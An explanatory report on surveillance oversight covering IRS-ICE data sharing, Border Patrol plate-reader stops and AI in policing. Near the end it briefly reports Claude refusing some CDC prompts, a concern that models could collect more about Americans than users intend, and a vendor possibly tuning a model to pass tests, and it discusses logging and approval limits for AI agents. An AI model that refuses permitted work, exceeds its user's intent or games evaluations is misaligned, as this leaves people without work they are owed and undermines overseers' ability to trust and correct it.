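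The annex permitted work of this kind, so the move does not prove that anyone defied Congress. The public record does not settle whether analysts later used the tools on Americans' commercial records. Congress had ended a named program, and most legislators and the public could not follow its parts once they had new names and secret budgets.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

US tax records have unusually strong legal protection. Section 6103 of the tax code requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to keep them confidential unless a specific exception applies. One exception lets federal officers obtain limited information, including an address, for a criminal investigation unrelated to taxes. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, which include their home addresses, but deportation is normally a civil matter, so it does not qualify for this exception by itself.

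In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, which the order called "information silos". On April 7 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement that let ICE request the addresses of people under criminal investigation, such as for staying in the country after a final removal order. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal, according to WGAU's *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026).

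The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later reconstructed how the sharing worked. As TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) recounts, ICE sent a request on June 27 covering more than 1.2 million people. That was far too many to check by hand, so the IRS wrote a program to do the matching:

1. The program rejected any entry without a usable address.
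2. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number and the account showed recent activity, the program compared the names.
3. If ICE had supplied no number, both the name and the address had to match IRS records exactly.
4. For each match, the IRS gave ICE the person's last known address.

The first step matters because the exception requires the requesting agency to supply the person's address as well as the name. An agency that has only a name can't use the tax files to find out where someone lives. But the program checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code. Entries stating that the person had refused to provide an address passed if someone had typed a dummy ZIP code such as 99999, and entries with a five-digit house number passed without any ZIP code.

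The program also wrongly withheld some addresses that ICE could have received under the agreement. It treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different, and a middle name in the wrong field could prevent a match. TIGTA looked for examples of both kinds of error but did not count them, and it could not trace ICE's entries back to their source. Nobody has published a figure for how many addresses belonged to the wrong person.

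In August the IRS gave ICE addresses for 47,289 records, about 4 percent of the request. The IRS later estimated that ICE's address information had been incomplete or insufficient in less than 5 percent of these, or fewer than about 2,400 records.

ICE had also not met the IRS's security standards. An IRS review in November 2023 had found faults in how ICE protected tax data, and ICE then missed three consecutive deadlines to submit a plan to correct them. It submitted a plan in July 2025, after requesting the addresses, but gave no completion dates. It also missed the next deadline, in January 2026. The IRS had scheduled a new inspection for that April, but a partial government shutdown postponed it.

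### What the courts and the inspector general stopped

Two lawsuits in Washington, D.C., produced rulings that seem to conflict. In the first, immigrant groups asked a judge to block the agreement. The judge refused in May 2025, concluding that the law allows the IRS to share limited information for criminal investigations. An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026.

In the second case, brought by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, the court ordered the IRS in November 2025 to stop sharing data with DHS unless it strictly complied with the exception. Only officers personally and directly working on a criminal case could receive the data. In February 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law by disclosing taxpayers' information to ICE.

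The rulings differ largely because of their timing. The first judge ruled before ICE had requested anything, and so assessed an agreement that promised valid requests. By November, the court could examine an actual request for 1.2 million addresses and how the IRS had handled it.

| Date | Overseer's action | What it stopped | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First court declines to block the agreement | Nothing | Agencies had signed, but ICE had not yet made its request |
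| November 2025 | Second court limits sharing | Further transfers outside the exception | ICE had held about 47,000 addresses since August |
| November–December 2025 | TIGTA tells the IRS about invalid addresses | Nothing directly; the IRS rechecks its matches | Same |
| February 2026 | Second court finds the disclosures unlawful | Little new, since the earlier order already limited sharing | Same |
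| June 2026 | TIGTA publishes its report | Nothing; it makes no recommendations | DHS and ICE had promised not to use the data while the lawsuits continue |

TIGTA's work had more effect than the table shows. After its auditors reported the invalid addresses, the IRS confirmed the problem, notified DHS in January 2026 and admitted the errors in court in February. Lawyers for the Center for Taxpayer Rights then filed the published report as evidence with the appeals court, where their case was pending in June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Report on ICE Data Sharing Case Undercuts IRS Stance, Group Says* (2026).

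The IRS told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that DHS and ICE had confirmed they would not use the data. TIGTA did not examine whether ICE had acted on any of the addresses before that confirmation. An address is also hard to take back, because an officer who has read it may remember it or have copied it into another file.

### How the Border Patrol picks out drivers

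The Border Patrol mostly works within 100 miles of a land border or coast. In 2017 its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), received authority to run license plate readers inside the country, some of them hidden. Under the policy, agents were to remove the hidden cameras when an investigation ended.

In an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that many of these cameras had become permanent. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there. One camera in the Phoenix area was more than 120 miles from Mexico.

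The reporters interviewed eight former officials and read thousands of pages of records. Together with later reporting on financial data, their account gives this sequence:

1. Cameras record passing plates. The Border Patrol can add data from a Drug Enforcement Administration network, and over the years it has also drawn on private companies and on readers that local police bought with federal grants.
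2. Software looks for unusual "patterns of life", such as a quick trip to the border region and back, or a route that seems to avoid checkpoints.
3. An agent examines the flagged vehicle. In some cases, agents also look at the driver's financial activity.
4. The agent tips off a local officer, sometimes in a WhatsApp group.
5. The officer finds a traffic violation and stops the car.
6. Officers question the driver about the trip and often search the vehicle.

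The reporters could not determine how the software defines an odd route.

DHS's analysis of Americans' financial data became public in September 2026. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified two Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, one in Spokane, Washington, and one in Laredo, Texas. CBP would not say whether other sectors have them.

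### The reason given and the real reason

The traffic violation in step 5 makes the stop legal. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver they have good reason to believe has broken a traffic law, even if their real aim is to investigate something else. Such violations are easy to find. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for." A judge deciding whether the stop was lawful may therefore need to consider only the driver's speed or license plate, not the software. Police need further justification to hold the driver longer or search the car without consent, so the tip is more likely to come up in those cases.

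| Driver | What drew the Border Patrol's attention | Reason given for the stop | What police found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, Texas, 2022 | Overnight business trip to a town near the border | A traffic violation | Nothing |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, 2025 | His route, with a suspicion of contraband | Driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | Cash from his employer's customers; no charges |
| Kyle Olson, Montana, 2026 | Financial activity and past arrests | Partly obstructed license plate | Marijuana products; charges followed |

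Schott learned what lay behind his stop by suing. His lawyers questioned Babb under oath and recovered some messages from a group chat with federal agents that Babb had deleted. Olson found out because he faced charges, which entitled him to see some of the government's evidence. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* recounts that this evidence included a document by a Border Patrol agent who had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". A driver whom police search and release would probably never find out without suing.

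Even courts may not learn of the program's role in a case. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had tried to keep the program out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details. Babb said he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which indicates that there was a tip but not who sent it. CBP also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that reporters had requested.

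### CBP's defense and the evidence for it

CBP told the AP that the plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that policy, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. As for the financial records, Gizmodo reports that CBP would not say which activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, adds in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that CBP refuses to explain how it acquired the records.

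The source matters because the law treats different records differently. Since a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, banks' customer records have had little constitutional protection. Congress restored some protection by statute in 1978, but outsiders can't tell whether CBP complied without knowing where it gets its data. In another DHS case, The Intercept (2025) reported that federal agents in Hawaii found a man's address using a money transfer company's records of 11 payments to people in Mexico. ICE agents watched the address and later arrested him.

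Keeping camera locations secret has a plausible purpose, since smugglers could drive around the cameras if they knew where they were. The Dutch government made a similar argument for keeping SyRI's risk model secret. But the need to hide camera locations doesn't explain why a judge shouldn't see the tip in private, or why CBP can't publish how many stops the program leads to and how many of them turn up a crime.

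Without those numbers, the evidence on whether the program works is anecdotal and contradictory. One former agent in California put the success rate at 85 percent once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car and finding nothing, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The three may have been describing different places and kinds of stop. Olson's case shows that a tip can lead to contraband, although Olson said the marijuana came from the licensed California farm where he worked.

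OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Ed Markey wrote to CBP asking for details about the plate readers and their use. CBP is not obliged to answer a letter from one senator.

### The federal offices meant to review such uses

DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints about the department's conduct and advises its leaders. It would be a natural place to complain about one of these stops, though it cannot order the Border Patrol to change anything. In March 2025 DHS announced that it was eliminating nearly all of the office's roughly 150 jobs, along with those in two ombudsman offices that handled immigration complaints. A spokesperson said the three offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries".

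Civil rights groups sued in April, arguing that DHS could not close offices that Congress had created. In May DHS told the court that it had not abolished the offices and would staff them again to carry out their legal duties. But the law governing the civil rights office sets no minimum staff, so the office can legally exist while investigating very few complaints.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more independent. The Senate confirms its five members for six-year terms. In January 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, without giving a cause. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, according to The Record, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

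LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled their removal unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling that summer while it considered the government's appeal. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting LeBlanc and Felten before a hearing scheduled for October.

The board members' case became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision covers the heads of most independent regulatory agencies. The board investigates and advises but does not regulate, so its members may still be able to argue that the decision does not cover them. The dispute was apparently still unresolved on November 13, 2026, when James's *Court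 Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the court to side with the members.

The weakening of these offices does not explain everything that happened. The Border Patrol program began about a decade ago and grew while the civil rights office was fully staffed. The board reviews counterterrorism, so traffic stops aimed at drugs and the use of tax records for deportation might have fallen outside its remit even with all five members. Neither body could have blocked the IRS agreement, but both could have asked for documents and published what they found. In the tax case, an inquiry of that kind by TIGTA helped bring the errors into court.

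### Permission to collect and permission to use

The agencies in these cases generally had authority to collect the original data. The IRS needs addresses to collect taxes, and CBP had approval for its plate readers. The harm came from later uses, most of which required no approval from outside the agencies. Chicago police likewise took scores meant for outreach and used them in enforcement, and New York officers searched plate data for immigration agencies.

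The Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal privacy law, leaves room for agencies to move data from one purpose to another. It generally forbids them to disclose a person's records without consent, but it makes an exception for any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them. An agency can create a routine use by publishing a notice and inviting comments, without approval from a court or outside board. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

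Section 6103 is stricter because it limits what the IRS may release and for which purpose. It gave the court in the second lawsuit a definite rule to apply. Schott and Olson have no such rule to rely on when they object to the software that picked them out. But Section 6103 did not stop the first transfer, because the agencies themselves decided whether the request met the exception. The court intervened more than three months after the IRS had handed over the addresses.

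Before the transfer, an independent reviewer with a copy of ICE's request and a random sample of 100 matches could have found the dummy ZIP codes within a day or so. If 4 percent of the matches had a faulty address, a sample of that size would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer could also have asked whether ICE really had 1.2 million people under criminal investigation.

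Section 6103 already has separate exceptions for terrorism and for imminent danger to life, and agencies can wait for a reviewer to examine a request for more than a million addresses. Both facts weaken the usual objection that such checks rebuild the interagency barriers that hampered counterterrorism before 2001, though it has some force when an officer needs one address to prevent an attack.

When a rule restricts one agency's files, the government can still seek the data elsewhere. In June 2026, TaxProf Blog (2026) cited a Politico report that DHS and ICE were trying to obtain individual taxpayer identification numbers from private companies through procurement contracts. The IRS issues these numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number, including many immigrants without legal status. Critics called the plan a way around the court orders that restrict what the IRS may share.

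## What the record implies for more capable AI in surveillance

The IRS could match ICE's 1.2 million entries with a simple program because each entry had fields for a name and address. Much of what police hold, such as tips, warrants, interview notes and video, is messier, and until recently a person had to read or watch it. Language models, AI systems that can read, summarize and write text, now do part of that work. Some can also act as agents, carrying out a series of steps, such as searches, from one instruction.

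### What agencies use AI for in 2026

ICE officers use a Palantir tool called ELITE to find people they may want to deport. The tool uses generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public list of its AI systems. It also maps possible targets and gives each address a confidence score (Laperruque, 2026, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*). A second ICE system summarizes tips from the public, and analysts see the summary before they read the tip, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*.

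*DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* (FEDagent) reports that the FBI listed 50 AI uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. That count includes older technology such as facial recognition, so it doesn't measure growth in the FBI's use of language models. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes local police departments using AI to draft reports from body-camera footage and to search jail calls, social media records and case files.

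The British government launched PoliceAI, a national center, in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Three of the nine regional organized crime units in England and Wales have a tool that looks for suspicious journeys in license-plate data, and Liberty Investigates' *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys* reports plans to extend it nationally. Police are also developing tools with Palantir to analyze the contents of mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

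US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among its uses (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

These accounts mostly describe AI that reads, matches and summarizes, and none describes an agent that decides for itself whom to investigate. The claims below about agents are therefore inferences from older systems.

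### Limits that depended on a shortage of staff

Police have never had enough analysts to examine everyone in their files. Germany's constitutional court made this point in 2023 when explaining why older privacy rules might not be enough for automated analysis.

AI has already removed some of this limit. Sims's *Launch of PoliceAI realised to “speed up investigations and fight crime”* reports that in an early British trial, software went through 800 hours of video from a kidnapping case in three hours. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that police cameras in London scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, leading to 44 arrests. That is about 39,000 scans per arrest, and no police force would pay officers to compare that many faces with a list of wanted people to make one arrest.

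If a shortage of staff no longer protects people from surveillance, the law has to limit how many people police may examine and set what evidence they need first. This is an inference, but some laws already work this way. The German judgment requires stronger evidence for broader analysis, and FBI staff need approval before they run a batch of searches on Section 702 data.

The shortage of staff also protected criminals. In the kidnapping case, the quick review led to an early guilty plea, and it would be perverse to make detectives watch 800 hours of video by hand. But those detectives already had a crime to investigate and a reason to look at that video. In Watford's example, police record a protest with a drone and use AI to follow one of the marchers long afterward. A shortage of staff hindered both uses, but a written limit can allow the first and forbid the second.

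### How many reviewers would be enough

Reviewing reports before release kept most of the worst fusion center drafts inside DHS, but it delayed acceptable ones by months. The reviewers had 610 drafts to review over 13 months, about 47 a month.

Suppose that AI lets the same officers write 50 times as many reports, that a careful review takes one hour, and that each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work. DHS would then have about 2,350 reports a month to review and would need about 20 full-time reviewers. All three numbers are assumptions, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

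| Reports a month | Reviewers needed at 15 minutes each | At one hour each | At four hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (the rate in 2009–2010) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 470 (10 times as many) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2,350 (50 times as many) | 5 | 20 | 78 |

A federal department can afford twenty reviewers, but a small state center like Maine's could not. An agency that doesn't add reviewers has to read only a sample of reports, spend less time on each one, let reports wait, or limit how many its officers file. Limiting reports may be the best choice when many of them are worthless, as they were at DHS.

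Review can fail even when somebody checks every result. A man named Choudhury learned after his arrest that facial recognition software had flagged him as a possible suspect. Thames Valley Police admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had looked at the images themselves before arresting him. The officers had compared the same two faces as the software and made the same mistake. They might have caught it with different evidence, such as proof of where he was at the time of the crime.

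Just Security reports that DHS has classified AI that translates and extracts information from phones as having no effect on people's rights because a person reviews the output. That review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer reads only the translation instead of opening the original message.

### What an agent's log would need to record

Search logs were designed for people who run one search at a time. Suppose an officer tells an agent to find everyone connected to a certain address. The agent might run 400 searches of arrests, license plates and jail calls, choosing each one based on what it found in the last. The log could contain 400 entries with the same vague reason. If the agent has its own account, the entries might not include the officer's name.

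For an auditor to make sense of this, the log would have to link each search to:

- the officer who gave the instruction, and its exact wording;
- the case number and purpose;
- the records the agent opened, including any it left out of its answer;
- what officers did with the result, such as a stop or a report.

The last item is often missing from today's logs. A court would need it in cases like the Border Patrol's traffic stops, where the officer's report left out who had sent the tip.

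The closest precedent for overseeing AI agents is the FBI's experience with batch searches, where improper searches almost disappeared once every batch needed approval. An FBI attorney can read the list of search terms before approving a batch, but no such list exists in advance for an agent that chooses its searches as it goes. The attorney could instead approve limits, such as which databases the agent may search and how many people it may look up, and the agent would have to stop and request approval before going further. No public evidence shows how well this would work, but it would be easy to test on old cases.

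Outside overseers would also need access to the log. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies gives each prompt a risk score, but the company can't see the scores or the prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That secrecy is reasonable for classified work, but it means only the government can check the log unless a court, Congress or an inspector general demands it.

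### Testing models that keep changing

Chicago's police dismissed RAND's evaluation of their model because it covered version 1 and they had since reached version 5, which no one outside the department had tested. Agencies that use language models could raise the same objection every few months.

Police forces could solve part of this problem by testing each new model before they use it. The court record in Anthropic's case contains evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. The company has to supply a new model to update it, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model on prompts that resemble real work before they approve it. A police force could run a similar test on a fixed set of old cases, perhaps in days, to check whether each new model finds the right address or summarizes a tip correctly.

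The force would have to repeat the test when it changed the model's instructions or connected it to another database, because either change can affect the results. It would also need to keep the test cases from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the model to pass.

A test of this kind can't show whether the police should have the tool. For example, it would not have revealed that Chicago's officers apparently used a list of likely victims to look for suspects. How officers use results probably changes more slowly than the software, so a field trial of one version can still be informative about the next. This inference would fail if the new version could do something quite different, such as act as an agent.

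Under current guidance, British police should check whether a tool affects some groups more than others. But *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* finds that the guidance offers little help on how to run an evaluation, and that forces rarely carry out or publish evaluations.

### Why fewer errors may not be enough

Better models should make fewer mistakes per search, but total mistakes can still rise if easier searching leads police to run many more searches. For example, a hypothetical department runs 1,000 searches a month and identifies the wrong person in 1 percent of them, or 10 cases. A new model cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent but makes searching so easy that the department runs 50,000 searches a month, which raises the number of wrong identifications to 50.

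Some uses of AI in surveillance would be objectionable even if the system made no errors. For example, a system that correctly identified everyone at a lawful protest would be more dangerous than one that misidentified half of them.

The British researchers found a similar view when they brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to rate 13 uses of AI. The participants were open to most of the uses, and thought live facial recognition and maps of crime hot spots were acceptable with rigorous checks. But all four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how well it worked.

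Most participants came through the networks of a police anti-racism plan, so their ratings don't measure public opinion. But half of them worked for the police, and the group did not reject technology in general. The EU's ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile reflects the same reasoning, since it makes no exception for accurate software.

### The argument about "synthetic suspicion"

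Laperruque, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, argues that AI is starting to replace evidence as the basis for police action. Police in a free society need evidence of wrongdoing before they use force or search someone. That requirement no longer restrains them if they act on suspicion produced by software without knowing the facts behind it. Laperruque calls this "synthetic suspicion".

An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that a raid had followed an "ELITE lead." He compared the tool to Google Maps because it shows how many people are in an area and how likely they are to be there, but he did not know what data lay behind the recommendation. His testimony is good evidence that officers can act on a tool's recommendation without knowing its basis. It is weaker evidence that AI created the suspicion, because DHS describes the AI in ELITE as reading addresses from existing records.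 The AI may have helped officers decide where to go and not whom to suspect, although a raid on a neighborhood also affects people who were never listed as targets.

Facial recognition fits the argument better. Laperruque cites at least three cases reported in the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match. A training presentation for Chicago police advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

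Representative Bennie Thompson has said that ICE officials described a match by the agency's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as "definitive". By his account, an officer is allowed to ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. This is a politician's summary of what officials said, and ICE's written policy may differ. If his account is accurate, the app's result outweighs better evidence. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the app misidentified the same woman twice during one raid.

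Traffic stops are a harder case. Laperruque cites a woman whom an officer stopped on a road trip in September 2025 because software had flagged her route as suspicious. In most such stops, though, the legal ground is a real traffic violation, and the software's output is only the officer's motive for making the stop. Requiring better evidence would therefore change little, and requiring officers to disclose the software's role would do more.

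A skeptic could also say that police acting on thin suspicion is nothing new. Officers have long relied on anonymous tips and hunches, and Los Angeles' LASER program put people on a list by adding up points, without any AI. The known wrongful arrests also don't give an error rate. British police run more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on their national database alone, and nobody has published how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

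These objections narrow the argument but don't defeat it. A court can ask an officer to explain a hunch, but the officer in Oregon could not have explained the software's recommendation. Software can also produce far more leads than informants can. The record supports a rule that lets police use an AI result to decide where to look but requires them, before they stop, search or detain someone, to write down facts that would justify doing so without the software. This rule would not have prevented every traffic stop, but it would have required more than a face match before someone spent months in jail.

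### Could AI do the auditing?

The opposing case is that AI can strengthen oversight. Human auditors read samples, get tired and know only their own files, while software could compare every search with the case it was meant for. Software could also apply the same criteria everywhere, whereas Los Angeles police areas each ran LASER their own way.

The best evidence so far comes from a pilot that London's Metropolitan Police ran with Palantir. The force combined records it already held on its own staff to look for warning signs, such as unusual overtime or repeated misuse of police computer systems. In one week, it arrested two officers and suspended two more. It began assessing 98 officers for misconduct over abuse of the shift-scheduling system and sent warnings called prevention notices to about 500 others. It also began assessing 42 senior leaders who had apparently spent too little time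 in the office.

These are large numbers for a week's work, and some of the people counted have power in the organization. But the figures come from the force itself and mostly describe suspicions. The force has not said how many of the software's warnings turned out to be false, or how many of these officers its ordinary methods would have found. In a better test, investigators would examine two groups of officers, one chosen by the software and one at random, without knowing which was which.

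Officers objected in much the same terms as the public does. The Police Federation, which represents them, called the system "automated suspicion" and warned that untested software could misread their records, according to OECD's *Metropolitan Police Use Palantir AI to Flag Officer Misconduct Raises Rights Concerns* (2026). This objection has some weight because the force sent prevention notices to 30 officers it suspected of being undeclared Freemasons, while describing those suspicions as "uncorroborated". The announcement does not specify whether the software or a person first flagged them.

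The pilot may also spread to a new purpose. Feldman reports in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* that, after the pilot, the force was considering wider use of AI in criminal investigations.

The possible gain for search logs is easy to estimate. This example uses a log the size of Shelton's, with 2.67 million entries, and three invented percentages: 0.5 percent of the searches are improper, and an AI auditor flags 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper ones.

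| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,680 | 26,567 | 37,247 |
| Not flagged | 2,670 | 2,630,083 | 2,632,753 |

About 29 percent of the flagged searches would be improper, compared with 0.5 percent of a random sample. But if each flag took ten minutes to check, one reviewer with 120 hours a month would need more than four years to check them all. The agency would have to start with the worst cases or the officers with the most flags.

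The 80 percent figure is the most doubtful assumption. An AI auditor that sees only the word "investigation" has no more information than a human reading it. To do better, it needs the case files and, for plate searches, other agencies' logs. That access creates another data platform, which needs the same limits on who may search it and why. The agency should also not be the only one running the auditor. In Maine, the auditors presumed that no law required the center to delete its records, and software given the same presumption would approve every entry faster.

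### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit surveillance through its contracts. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company and formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

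Amodei's case is based on a gap in the law that lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't rule out mass surveillance. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

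The government's case is partly about who should decide. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (quoted by Common Dreams). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues that a military that depends on a supplier's software can't plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

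The government's argument from democracy has merit, since voters can't remove a company's executives and another supplier might impose worse rules. But the argument is strongest where legislators have made a decision. They have mostly left the question of purchased data open, so "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to the agency that wants the data.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz) and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) report the earlier orders.

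| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks the government's measures while the case continues |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most claims, finding unlawful retaliation for its public criticism |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

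The courts disagreed about the danger as well as the law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

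Both could be partly right, because a model can be trained to refuse some requests even if nobody at the company can switch it off. In 2025, for example, Claude declined some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. Both cases are about how the government treated a supplier, so neither will settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

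The dispute suggests that a supplier is a weak check on how the government uses its AI. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, much as a city council can refuse to approve a tool. After signing, it could not audit the Pentagon's use of Claude. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company had no direct view of that use. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two restrictions had not held back the military's use of its models. The limits may have deterred some uses, but there is no public evidence that they stopped any.

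An agency can also buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal therefore protects people only if its competitors refuse too. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage other companies from refusing.

### Current rules in the United States and Britain

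US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses and must decide which are "high-impact". The White House's Office of Management and Budget defines a use as high-impact when the AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The office requires extra safeguards for these uses, including testing before deployment. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave the label to 35 of its law enforcement uses in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

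The weakness is that each agency classifies its own tools. DHS lists ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". That classification is hard to reconcile with the Oregon testimony, in which an officer traced a raid to a lead from the tool, though it may be defensible for software that only reads addresses from warrants. The lists are also incomplete, since the Justice Department withholds some information from its own.

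Britain has fewer rules specific to police AI. Central government departments must publish how they use algorithms, but police forces need not, and only two records from police forces had appeared by 2025. PoliceAI is preparing a public register. A first version was expected in autumn 2026, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. Researchers have counted more than 70 AI tools in use by police in England and Wales (Cardoso, 2026, *Police use of AI*).

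This table compares both systems with controls that had some effect in earlier cases.

| Control | Where it had some effect | US federal agencies | Police in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | New York's surveillance law | Yearly lists, some details withheld | Register in preparation; existing standard is optional for police |
| Testing before use | West Midlands violence model | Required for high-impact uses, which agencies identify themselves | PoliceAI has a testing lab; most guidance is voluntary |
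| Approval of large searches | FBI batch jobs | Required for Section 702 data, but not for AI in general | No general rule for AI |
| An outside body that can order changes | Gangs Matrix notice | Courts, if somebody can sue | Courts and the Information Commissioner |

Britain's main advantage, shown in the last row, is that the Information Commissioner can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The United States has the stronger disclosure rule. Neither country has a general requirement to log an agent's searches in a way an outsider could follow.

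London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for new legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso, who works for the civil liberties group Liberty, agrees that legislating for each technology would be impractical and wants one set of rules for all such tools. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* proposes independent testing, a traceable record of each decision, a named person responsible for it, a right to know about and challenge it, and a regulator to enforce these requirements.

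The evidence for these proposals varies. Traceable records helped reviewers find and reduce the FBI's improper searches. The right to know would have helped drivers like Alek Schott, who had to sue to learn why the police had stopped him. Naming a responsible person is less promising by itself, since New York's plate-reader logs already identified who ran each search, and nobody asked those people to justify their searches.

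PoliceAI's lab has a conflict of interest that independent testing would avoid. The College of Policing's *National innovation landscape* lists the lab's tasks as building, testing and assuring AI tools, and PoliceAI also helps forces adopt them. The lab's staff may well be rigorous, and they will know the tools better than any outsider, but if a tool fails its tests, they will have to report that their own product doesn't work.
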